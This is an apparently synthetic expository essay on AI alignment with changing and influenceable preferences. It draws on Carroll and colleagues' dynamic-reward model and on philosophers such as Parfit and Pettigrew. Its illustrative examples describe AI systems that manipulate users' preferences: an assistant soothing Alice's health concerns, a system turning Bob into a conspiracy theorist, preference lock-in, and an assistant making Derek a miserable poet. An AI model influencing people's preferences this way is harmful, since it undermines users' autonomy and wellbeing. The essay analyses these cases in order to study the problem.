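# Why changing preferences remain hard to serve even when all of them are known

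## The claim that knowing every preference would not be enough

People's preferences change over a lifetime, and sometimes within an evening. This creates a problem for anyone who acts on another person's behalf, because serving people usually means serving what they want, and a person may want one thing now and the opposite later. Philosophers and economists have long argued about this problem. More recently, it has become a practical concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to people's preferences.

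Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduce the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food from then on. Some time later, she tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food.

Alice stated both instructions plainly, and the first anticipated the second. If the assistant refuses to order the fast food, it follows what she wanted last month over what she wants now. If it places the order, her first instruction has no effect in the one situation she gave it for. Asking her again will not help, since she will repeat what she has just said. Doing nothing is not neutral either, because then she gets no fast food, which is what she asked for last month.

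In Carroll and colleagues' second version of the story, the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her worries about her health instead of continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and truly satisfied. The final Alice endorses how things went, while the initial Alice might have found the outcome horrifying and called it manipulation. Again, both views are known. This time the assistant itself caused the change of mind that now counts in its favour. In the first version it did not cause the change, but it still has to side with one Alice or the other.

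### Selves, preferences and reward functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as Alice's preference for a salad over a burger. A preference change, in the strict sense, is a change in how a person ranks the same outcomes. People often change their behavior without changing their preferences in this sense. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities, and stops when she no longer thinks so, has changed a belief but still dislikes cavities as much as before. Someone who turns down breakfast because he has just eaten it does not like breakfast any less in general.

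Alice's second request could have such an explanation. Perhaps a new blood test came back clean, or perhaps it is late and she is very hungry. Carroll and colleagues do not say. The problem is hard when she has the same information as before but now cares more about the pleasure of eating and less about her health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to think such changes happen, although some writers hold that only beliefs and circumstances change, not underlying preferences. The reasons are these: habit and imitation successfully explain some behaviour, behaviour correlates with hormones and age, most people have experienced such changes while growing up, and self-restraint makes little sense if one's motives cannot change. The physiological evidence is perhaps the weakest for present purposes, because hunger and arousal come and go, but the problem arises as long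 as some cases are real.

"Earlier Alice" and "later Alice" are two selves, where a self is a person at one time, with the preferences they have then. This does not mean that Alice is literally two people, though some philosophers come closer to that view. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, recommends that he treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, on whose behalf his current self decides. Someone who rejects that picture still has to address Alice's case.

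Engineers need something that a machine can maximise, and this is where reward functions come in. A reward function is a rule that gives each step of events a number for how good it is: in this situation the assistant did that, this new situation resulted, and the step was worth so much. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive situations and a₀, a₁, a₂ the assistant's actions, a system with a fixed reward function R is built to maximise the expected value of

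R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

up to the last step. Whose reward function is it, though, and where does it come from? Carroll and colleagues answer informally that a person's reward function at a given time is whatever the best available learning technique would produce if someone used it then to find out how the person evaluates each possible step. It therefore picks up moods, cravings and mistaken beliefs along with preferences proper, and they accept this as a fact about current methods.

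An alignment objective is the single quantity that an AI system's designers build it to maximise. With only one reward function, the objective is just the sum above, and it is easy to miss that someone chose it. With two Alices there are two functions, and at the same step one gives the higher number to refusing and the other to ordering. The sum has no definite value until someone decides whose R goes into it. If people's preferences change, designers have to specify which selves' evaluations count, and how.

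That question doesn't arise in most alignment methods, because they assume one fixed reward function. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two widely used methods for training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model to turn those judgements into a score, then train the first model to score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, makes the same assumption.

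The assumption has a respectable ancestry. Rational choice theory supplied theorems, the most famous by von Neumann and Morgenstern, on which a single utility function can represent the preferences of anyone who obeys certain axioms of consistency. It is convenient too, since a developer can collect people's comparisons once and optimise afterwards. And the usual statistical model of human choice makes change hard to see. It sets the probability that a person chooses option c as

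P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c to that person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Because U stays fixed, the model can account for someone who chooses differently on two occasions only by calling the difference noise. Give it Alice's two instructions as two observations of one choice, and the best fit is that she finds refusing and ordering equally good, or else that she chooses at random. Neither is true of Alice at any time in the story. The practice has outlasted the criticism, at least so far: Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still find that most approaches treat preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise.

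### Not knowing what someone wants, and not knowing which wants should count

An assistant, or the people who design it, may not know what Alice wants. They may be unsure whether she meant "any future request" to cover her birthday, or whether her second request is a joke. These are empirical questions, which they can answer by asking her, watching her, or collecting more data. But even if they knew all of that, they might still not know which of her wants should count. This second kind of ignorance is normative, and it is much less clear what they could observe to resolve it.

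Philosophers draw the same distinction more generally. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) uses a definition from William MacAskill and co-authors, in which moral uncertainty is uncertainty about evaluative matters, not descriptive ones. It adds that which moral theory to favour may remain an open question even after people have solved every descriptive problem. Pettigrew contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to adopt a child. The first depends on how likely rain is and how much he minds getting wet, and if he is unsure about the rain, he can check a forecast. If he adopts, he expects parenthood to change what he values. He might forecast that change perfectly and still not know whether to decide by his present values, his later ones, or something else.

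The two kinds of ignorance often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session over three to five sessions, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some seem to have changed their answers because they came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions. Others appeared to waver at random, perhaps because of attention or the time of day.

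Which of these happened to a given participant is an empirical question, and a longer study could answer it better. This one lasted two weeks at most and used invented patients, so it offers evidence about short-run instability but hardly any about how people change over decades. Keswani and colleagues also ask whether an AI system should align with the earlier moral preference, the later one, neither, or some average when preferences change. They think the answer depends on the kind of change. They say a judgement that has matured through exposure and reflection should influence the system, but a slip due to fatigue should not. Most people would agree, but the kidney data don't establish which changes should count. The facts about fatigue are relevant only because Keswani and colleagues, and their readers, already hold a view about that.

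A complete record of someone's preferences does not show which changes in them are justified. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preference-based frameworks tend to treat every preference change as equally valid, since they usually leave out the details that would justify some changes and not others. For example, if Alice gives one instruction and later a different one, an accurate log shows the order in which she wanted things, but the second instruction isn't obviously right just because it came later.

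### What Carroll and colleagues claim

Carroll and colleagues make this claim in a discussion of limitations near the end of their paper. In their formal model, a person's reward function can change, and the system's actions can change it. They assume throughout that the reward functions, and the way each gives rise to the next, are already known. In practice someone would have to learn them, which would be difficult. Carroll and colleagues argue that this simplification helps their case, because even "with full knowledge of human (stated) preferences", "there seems to be no neat resolution ...". They infer that the difficulty is "inherent to handling preference changes themselves" and not "an artifact of uncertainty over them".

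One way to test whether ignorance of what people want causes the problem is to assume that ignorance away. If the problem remains, ignorance is not the cause, or not all of it. The assistant is therefore assumed to know every self that Alice could become, how each would evaluate every step, and how the assistant's own behaviour would affect which of those selves comes about. It could foresee the fast-food request on the day that Alice forbade it. Even with this knowledge, there "seems" to be no "neat" resolution, though this cautious wording leaves open the possibility of imperfect ones.

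The bracketed word "stated" is also important to the claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "stated preferences" for direct comparisons between options, such as saying which of two answers is better. Carroll and colleagues must mean something broader, since their reward functions come from whatever learning technique is used, and some techniques infer preferences from behavior. Here, a stated preference is best understood as what a person says or shows they want when asked, as opposed to what they would want under better conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes "ideally considered" preferences as those one would have after thorough, calm deliberation with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning.

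Nobody in the story has consulted an Alice like that, and she might or might not side firmly with one of the two actual Alices. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related idea, a "true reward function" that would capture what a person wants the system to optimise across all of their selves. They doubt that anyone could access it and are not sure it exists. Because of the bracketed word, their claim does not depend on those doubts. If Alice did have one true reward function, someone who knew it would know more than the claim covers, and the claim does not rule out that this extra knowledge would settle everything.

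### Three readings of "inherent"

On the weakest reading, which we can call the survival reading, calling the difficulty inherent means only that it remains even when all stated preferences are known. Someone who accepts this reading can still believe that there is a right answer for Alice, even an easy one, as long as reaching it requires something besides her stated preferences, such as a principle about which changes of mind deserve respect or an account of what is good for her whether she wants it or not. Refuting the survival reading would require showing that the stated preferences, together with the facts about how they arise, determine what the assistant ought to do.

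The no-answer reading makes the bolder claim that there is no correct way to choose between the two Alices. Even someone who knew everything, including all moral truths, would have no correct choice to find. This claim does not follow from the survival reading. A judge can know every fact of a case and still be unsure what the law requires, but her uncertainty does not show that no law applies. Carroll and colleagues lean towards the no-answer reading in places, as when they say that their analysis supports the view that there may be no single, unambiguously correct objective. Elsewhere they assume, for the sake of argument, that there is exactly one correct way to behave, and contend only that a formal description of the situation might not reveal it.

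Read literally, the phrase "preference changes themselves" means that the difficulty comes from change as such and not from the more general fact that evaluators can conflict. To test this reading, suppose that Alice never changes her mind but shares an assistant and a food budget with a flatmate. Alice wants no junk food in the flat, and the flatmate wants a burger. Both have said so and neither will give way, so the assistant must again take a side, even though no one's preferences have changed. Preferences can also change without any conflict. Alice might switch from coffee to tea, having never minded what she would drink in later years.

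Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person's successive selves resemble separate people, but they say selves are the harder case because an AI system's actions can influence a person and what that person prefers. Pettigrew's account suggests further differences. Only the current self has the power to decide, and it passes that power on to the self that replaces it. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. Flatmates are not related to each other in this way, and an assistant does not usually determine which flatmates will come to exist. If features like these create a difficulty of their own, the phrase is accurate. If they do not, serving someone whose preferences change is just another case of serving people who want different things.

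## What full knowledge of changing preferences settles and what it leaves open

Before we assume that an assistant knows everything about how Alice's preferences change, we have to define what there is to know. Carroll and colleagues do this with a formal model called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (dynamic-reward model for short), which extends the standard model that engineers use for a system that acts step by step in a changing world.

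### The dynamic-reward model

The standard model, a Markov decision process, has four parts. The states describe the situations that can arise, such as what time it is and what Alice has in the fridge. The actions are what the system can do, such as place the order, refuse it or suggest soup. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for what action to take in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, H.

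Carroll and colleagues add the person to this. At every step the person is in some cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state corresponds to one self that the person could be, and each has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

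T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the person's next cognitive state is θ′, given that the current situation is s, the person's current state is θ, and the system takes action a. Because this probability can depend on a, what the assistant does today can affect what Alice wants tomorrow.

Each reward function assigns a number to every possible step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. For instance, Alice's health-minded self gives refusal a high number even when she is longing for a burger, and the model keeps that number alongside the low one from her burger-loving self.

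The argument assumes that the assistant already knows every part of this model. Carroll and colleagues sketch how someone might estimate them in practice. One would group people by their current cognitive state, run a reward-learning technique on each group, and estimate the transition rule from records of many people changing over time. This would work only under the demanding conditions that different people can share a cognitive state, that they change in the same way from there, and that the records cover enough cases.

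Full knowledge in this sense still has limits. The transition rule may tell the assistant only how likely a change is. If Alice has a 30 percent chance of giving up her diet by March, the assistant knows that chance but not whether she will give it up. The model also includes only reachable selves, those that at least one policy has some chance of producing, so it leaves out a perfectly informed Alice if no policy could produce her. And although the assistant knows what each self thinks, a self may be badly mistaken about the world.

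The model also leaves out how much one self's evaluation should count against another's and which changes of mind deserve respect, because these are the questions in dispute.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

To find out what one self thinks of a whole policy, add up that self's ratings of all the steps and take the expected value:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)]

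Here π is the policy. The same θ is used to rate every step, even if the person's preferences change along the way. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy gives a higher total. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every self the person could become.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is about Bob, whose AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it exposes him at one step, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. The outside world never changes, so each self's ratings depend only on what the system does. Natural Bob rates inaction +10 and exposure −100. Influenced Bob, the conspiracy theorist, rates inaction −100 and exposure +100.

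Suppose the system exposes Bob at k of the H steps. The totals are then:

natural Bob: 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

influenced Bob: −100(H − k) + 100k = 200k − 100H

Each additional exposure lowers the total by 110 under natural Bob's ratings and raises it by 200 under influenced Bob's, so the best policy is never to expose him under the first set of ratings and always to expose him under the second. Over ten steps, never exposing Bob scores +100 with natural Bob and −1,000 with influenced Bob, while always exposing him scores −1,000 and +1,000. Exposing him half the time scores −450 and 0, which is not the best result for either Bob. The situation is normatively ambiguous, and more data about Bob would not help, because the system already knows what each Bob thinks and exactly how to produce either one.

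This result depends on the numbers chosen, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. If influenced Bob also disliked exposure, the ambiguity would disappear. They defend their numbers as ones a reward-learning technique might plausibly produce. If Bob despises conspiracy theorists, he may well say that he wants no such material even if he becomes one. It is perhaps less obvious that, once converted, he would want the system to convert him again if he lapsed. Still, the example only has to show that a person's selves can disagree in this way, and Alice's first instruction already has the same form.

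A more serious worry is that conspiracy theorists tend to believe false things. If influenced Bob rates exposure highly because he thinks it reveals a real plot, he and natural Bob may have the same underlying preferences but different beliefs. His preferences would then not have changed in the strict sense, and one could dismiss his ratings as a mistake. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward function, but they point out that separating beliefs from preferences still leaves a decision to make. A designer could, for instance, have every step rated as the person would rate it if they held correct beliefs. That rule is attractive, but a designer who adopts it is still deciding whose evaluation counts, which the data alone don't settle. The rule also wouldn't help if the two selves had the same beliefs, and the arithmetic doesn't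 depend on one of them being deluded.

The definition of normative ambiguity counts the preferences of every self that some policy could bring about, including influenced Bob, even if the system never creates him. Counting him is open to question, because under the policy of never exposing Bob, natural Bob is the only Bob who ever exists, and he thinks the policy is perfect. We could instead look for a policy that is optimal according to every self who actually exists under it. If Bob starts out natural, this criterion selects inaction, which seems right. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it selects exposing him forever, because he is then the only Bob who ever exists, and he approves.

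Sometimes this rule gives no answer. In the 2018 manuscript of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. She knows that writing it would raise her literary standards, and that the finished book would meet her present standards but not the higher ones. She will therefore regret writing it if she does, and regret not writing it if she doesn't, because her standards will have stayed the same. Whichever she chooses, the self who lives with the choice will think it was wrong, so leaving out the selves who never come to exist does not help her.

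### When change causes no trouble

Selves can change a great deal without creating normative ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Bob's but different ratings. The person's initial self gives inaction 5 and influence 0. The self that results from influence gives inaction 25 and influence 20. With k acts of influence over H steps, the totals are:

initial self: 5(H − k) = 5H − 5k

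influenced self: 25(H − k) + 20k = 25H − 5k

Both totals are highest when k is 0. The system can still change the person, and doing so would greatly change how they rate things, but both selves want it not to change them. There is no ambiguity by the definition above, because the same policy is best for every self this person could have.

This is change without conflict, like Alice's switch from coffee to tea. But agreement between selves does not settle every question. One of the objectives in the table below would still have the system influence this person, because the influenced self rates everything higher. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the objective, and think the system should respect a judgement that all of a person's selves share. That seems sensible, but it is also a normative judgement.

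Knowledge can also settle part of a question. In another of their examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either or leave Taylor stuck. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either career. A Taylor who had become a cook would prefer to have been steered towards cooking, and a Taylor who had become a teacher would prefer teaching. No option is best for all three versions of Taylor, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But all three agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. A system that knew this could rule out doing nothing, but the three would still not agree on which career it should encourage.

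Full knowledge would settle much of Alice's case. The assistant would know how long the craving would last, how much she would regret the meal, and whether encouragement would make her healthier or just miserable. It might find that both Alices would be content with a grilled chicken sandwich. Many apparent conflicts between selves probably have solutions like this, and an assistant that asked more questions would find them. The claim examined here is about the conflicts that remain.

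### Putting the preferences into the state

A reader may suspect that the problem comes from the notation. In ordinary decision theory, a person can value an umbrella when it rains and not when the sun shines. The state includes the weather, and a single function gives the value of carrying an umbrella in each kind of weather. Preferences could be treated the same way. The state would become the pair (s, θ), and a single fixed reward function could depend on both. Exposure would be bad when Bob is natural and good when he is influenced, and the designers would have a standard Markov decision process with one reward function to maximise.

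It is difficult to decide what that one function should be. The umbrella's owner can agree in the rain and in the sun about when an umbrella is worth carrying, but the two Bobs disagree about the same step. When Bob is a conspiracy theorist and the system exposes him again, influenced Bob gives that step +100 and natural Bob gives it −100, but the single function can assign it only one number.

The most natural choice is to use the rating of whichever self is present at the time, here +100, but this ignores natural Bob's opinion about what should happen to him if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues add that the choice is also arbitrary because a step begins with the person in θ_t and ends with the person in θ_{t+1}, so one could just as well use the later self's rating. Someone may have good reasons to favour the present self, but those reasons do not come from including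 θ in the state.

Without this choice, the larger state allows the reward to depend on Bob's preferences but doesn't specify how. Carroll and colleagues conclude that rewriting the problem this way either implicitly assumes a particular objective or leaves the objective open.

They also prove a more general result, which at first looks as though it favours the reply. Suppose that designers have settled on an objective U that gives a number to each complete history ξ, where a history records every situation, every action and every cognitive state along the way. Theorem 2 of the paper establishes that there is then an ordinary Markov decision process with exactly the same optimal policies. The construction is simple:

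1. Expand each state so that it contains everything that has happened so far.
2. Set the reward to zero at every step except the last.
3. At the last step, give the reward U(ξ) for the history that has just been completed.

The total reward for any history is then U(ξ), so a policy maximises expected reward in the new problem exactly when it maximises the expected value of U in the old one. In this sense, a problem with changing rewards can always become one with a single unchanging reward.

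But U has to be specified before the construction begins. If U is natural Bob's total over two steps, histories with no exposure, one exposure and two exposures end with rewards of 20, −90 and −200, and the optimal policy in the resulting decision process is inaction. If U is influenced Bob's total, the same histories end with −200, 0 and 200, and the optimal policy is constant exposure. Both are valid Markov decision processes with fixed rewards. The theorem holds equally for both, so it shows that a machine can pursue whichever objective its designers choose but gives them no reason to prefer either.

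Engineers face a similar step whenever a system has several goals, such as speed and safety. They have to combine the goals into one number before they can optimise, and how they combine them reflects a value judgement. Changing preferences add a further complication, because the system's actions affect which selves the person goes on to have, and so may affect whose evaluations are relevant.

### Eight objectives

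Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making the choice. Several use the inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step, as a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Any departure from that baseline counts as influence. The table gives the eight formulas in words.

| Objective | What the system is to do |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise the expected sum of all the steps' ratings, with each step rated by the self present at that step |
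| Final reward | Maximise the expected sum of all the steps' ratings, with every step rated by the self present at the end |
| Initial reward | Maximise the expected sum of all the steps' ratings, with every step rated by the self present at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Maximise the expected sum of all the steps' ratings, with each step rated by a weighted average of selves; a self's weight is the probability that it would have been present at that step under the inaction policy |
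| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward, using only policies that leave the probability of every sequence of selves the same as under the inaction policy |
| Myopic reward | Maximise the expected rating of the present step alone, by the self present now |
| Privileged reward | Maximise the expected sum of all the steps' ratings, with every step rated by one self that the designers have picked out as authoritative |
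| ParetoUD | Find a policy that every reachable self rates at least as highly as the inaction policy, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without making things worse for another |

The "UD" in the last of these names stands for unambiguous desirability, which means being at least as good as inaction according to every self. Economists use "Pareto" to describe an arrangement that cannot be made better for anyone without being made worse for someone else.

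Theorem 2, as stated, covers objectives that score one history at a time. It does not directly cover two objectives in the table, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, because they set conditions on the policy as a whole. This makes little difference to the reply about putting preferences into the state, because using either one would also be a designer's choice.

Someone who knew all the selves, all their ratings and the transition rule could work out what most of these formulas recommend in any situation. Privileged reward also requires someone to name the privileged self. But knowing all this doesn't determine which formula to use, and the formulas do not all recommend the same thing for Bob. Carroll and colleagues mention another candidate not listed here, minimax regret, which would choose the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall from any self's best policy.

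The long list of candidates shows that designers can agree on every fact about Bob, including what he wants and will want, and still build systems that treat him differently. It does not prove that all the candidates are wrong, since there are also many possible voting systems and some are better than others. But if one of these designers is right, it is because of something the model does not contain.

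### Not knowing what it will be like

In work from 2014 on the choices people make about their own lives, the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. The commentary *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* quotes her definitions. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and gives them new abilities to imagine and recognise such experiences in future. A personally transformative experience changes them deeply, for instance by changing their core preferences.

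The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates epistemic transformation with durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Someone who has never eaten durian can't learn what it tastes like, or how they will value it, just from being told that it smells of dead rats. They learn both from one bite, which needn't change what they care about. Other experiences both teach people something new and change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which shows people what love is like and tends to change their priorities.

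In the dynamic-reward model, someone who has never tasted durian has one reward function but doesn't know how it rates eating the fruit. Full knowledge of the reward functions would supply that rating. Someone whose core preferences are about to change has two reward functions that rate the same step differently, and full knowledge of both would still leave two different ratings.

Even when an assistant knows all of a person's stated preferences, a conflict between the person's earlier and later selves may come partly from ignorance and not only from different values. The assistant's knowledge does not correct those preferences for what the person has yet to experience. Suppose a man rates parenthood very low, and his later self, with a child, would rate it very high. The assistant knows both ratings, but the earlier one may be low partly because the man cannot imagine what it is like to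 love a child of his own. If so, some of the conflict comes from ignorance, and there is a reason to trust the later self.

Some cases come close to being pure. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than directing her own work, so the conservation job would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. Nothing in the story suggests that she would discover some truth about conformity. Her values would simply adjust to her surroundings. Even knowing all this, she still has to decide which values to choose by.

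The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces parts of Paul's account to earlier writers. David Lewis had discussed what only experience can teach, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit had argued in 2006 that rationality does not govern big decisions, because such decisions tend to transform the person who makes them. Her argument does not depend on ignorance of what the new life will be like. If she is right, Aneri could foresee every day of both careers and still have no rational way to choose between them. This conclusion is much stronger than the one about Bob. Bob's arithmetic shows only that no policy is best for both Bobs, and there could still be a good reason to side with one of them or a fair way to combine what they want.

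## Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

If there is a good reason to side with one Bob over the other, it might have to do with time. Perhaps a person's earlier preferences should decide, because the earlier self made the plan, or the later ones should, because the later self has to live with the result. Or perhaps we should judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. People use all three rules in ordinary life, and each corresponds to one of the eight objectives in the table above. Part of their appeal is that applying them requires knowing only when a person held each set of preferences, not which set is better.

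### Earlier preferences

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will never consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as him.

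Suppose she promises, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that she is still bound to the young man and that the older man cannot release her. In Pettigrew's modern counterpart, Fernando's pension scheme offers him a binding option to give 10 percent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando likes the idea now, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money.

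The argument for letting the earlier self decide is that people could not otherwise commit themselves to anything. Alice asked her assistant to refuse future requests because she expected to make them.

The matching objective is initial reward, where θ₀ is the self present at the start:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

If Bob starts out as his natural self, a system with this objective never shows him a conspiracy theory. But Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system can still have a reason to influence people, even though later changes in their preferences never enter the sum.

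Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, and that it shows him conspiracy material at every step. If he stopped believing the theories for some unrelated reason, he would no longer want this material, but the system would show it to him again and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. This is called lock-in. The objective was fixed by one set of preferences, and the system keeps the person at that set or returns him to it. The term comes from writers who worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person using one system. Relearning Bob's preferences every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same each time.

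Lock-in can also happen to someone doing something harmless. In a version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues analyse, a robot and a human player make onion soup together. The player wants a high score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. One player starts out caring only about delivering plates of soup. When they pass the onions, they could drop one into a pot on the way back, which would help the score. But they would then begin to enjoy handling onions and spend more time on it, which would lower the total reward as judged by their initial preferences. A robot that maximises reward by those initial preferences would therefore block the player from picking up the onion.

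The nobleman's wife also holds a man to his old preferences, and many readers will admire her for it, perhaps because he made a promise rather than because the preferences are old. Pettigrew's Blandine made no promise. She wanted for years to be a musician, but recently dropped the idea completely and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. It would be strange to tell her to join the band because that is what she used to want.

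Some philosophers deny that earlier preferences have any authority of their own. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, reports Krister Bykvist's 2003 view that a past preference about what should happen now counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. Viganò herself argues that a self's position in time does not affect its moral worth. The earlier self has more power over the later one only because causes come before their effects, and this does not justify using that power to stop the later self from living by its own principles. She infers that the later self has a "right to an open present". A young athlete, for example, may train for a professional career but should also get enough education to do something else if she stops caring about sport.

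This is sensible advice for the athlete, who can do both. It helps Fernando less, because his money can go to charity or to his children but not to both. Viganò gives each self an equal claim to pursue its own principles, so the earlier self's right limits the later self's. But when the two claims compete for the same money, their being equal does not determine who gets it.

Initial reward has a stranger flaw, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with the writer's curse, an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he will be averse to it and rate every step of that life −10. Yet the best policy by his initial ratings is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever.

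Here the system has changed Derek's preferences rather than frozen them, because the life he initially wants turns him into someone who does not want it. Maximizing initial reward would lead to the same policy however far below −10 the poet's misery went.

In one variant, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The outcome fully satisfies his original preferences, but his anxious new self rates it −5.

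Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people have made that choice and stood by it. One could defend the assistant on those grounds, but Derek accepted being an unhappy man who still wanted to write, and the assistant has turned him into a man who would rather not write at all.

### Why present-aim theory is only a loose match

Carroll and colleagues describe initial reward as broadly equivalent to what Parfit called the present-aim theory. Under this theory, people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Parfit contrasted it with the self-interest theory, under which people should do what will be best for them over their whole lives, even when it conflicts with what they want now.

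The present-aim theory is only loosely equivalent to the initial-reward objective, because a person's present aims can change while the initial reward function stays fixed. When the nobleman reaches fifty, under the present-aim theory he should act on the aims he has then, and so get the land back if he can. An assistant with the initial-reward objective would still serve the aims he had as a young socialist.

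A footnote in the paper suggests that the match may be better if the system re-plans. At each step t, it would treat the person's current self as the initial one, choose the plan with the highest total for the next H steps by that self's ratings, take the first action, and then start again:

R_θₜ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + … + R_θₜ(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}, s_{t+H})

If Bob recovers from his conspiracy theories, a re-planning system leaves him alone, because natural Bob's ratings are now the ones that count. The result is odder with Derek. The system encourages him until he becomes a poet, then stops once he hates being one. In this example his ambition returns when the encouragement stops, so the system begins again. Re-planning removes the lock-in, but the system also drops any plan for Derek when his preferences change.

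Even with re-planning, serving a person's current preferences differs from following Parfit's present-aim theory. The theory concerns what people have reason to do themselves, and someone may be entitled to gamble with their own future when an assistant is not entitled to do it for them. Parfit also considered versions of the theory that count the aims a person would have after careful deliberation, which may not be the aims they state. A person's present aims can also include doing right by their future self, in which case the theory would give them reason to attend to that self's wishes too.

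### Later preferences

Someone on a sofa, choosing between a run and a film, may think, "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it." This reasoning relies on the judgement of a later self who has been for the run. More generally, the case for later preferences is that people usually learn as they go and, when they judge in retrospect, can draw on everything that happened.

In 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that this kind of reasoning is often bad. One of her examples is a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant. If she has the child, she will love it and reasonably be glad that she had it. But her gladness will come from her attachment to that particular child, an attachment she does not have when she decides.

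Pettigrew's version is about Deborah, who has decided to have a baby and can try now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived while she carries it would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around age forty. Waiting would avoid that risk, and today she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and prefer having had that child to having had any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait. She would presumably also be glad if she did wait, which suggests that she can't decide by asking whether she would be glad of her choice.

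Pettigrew's diagnosis is that the reasoning compares the wrong things. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the Deborah who conceived now would rate her life with her actual child at 90, and the life she would have had by waiting at 60. Suppose that the Deborah who waited would rate her own life at 95. The glad thought compares 90 with 60, and both of those ratings come from the self who conceived now. Pettigrew thinks that the relevant comparison is between 90 and 95, in which each self rates the life it actually leads. If a and b are the two options, w_a and w_b the worlds that result, and the superscript shows which option produced the self doing the rating, then "I'll be glad I did it" compares

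Uᵃ(w_a) with Uᵃ(w_b)

when it should compare

Uᵃ(w_a) with Uᵇ(w_b)

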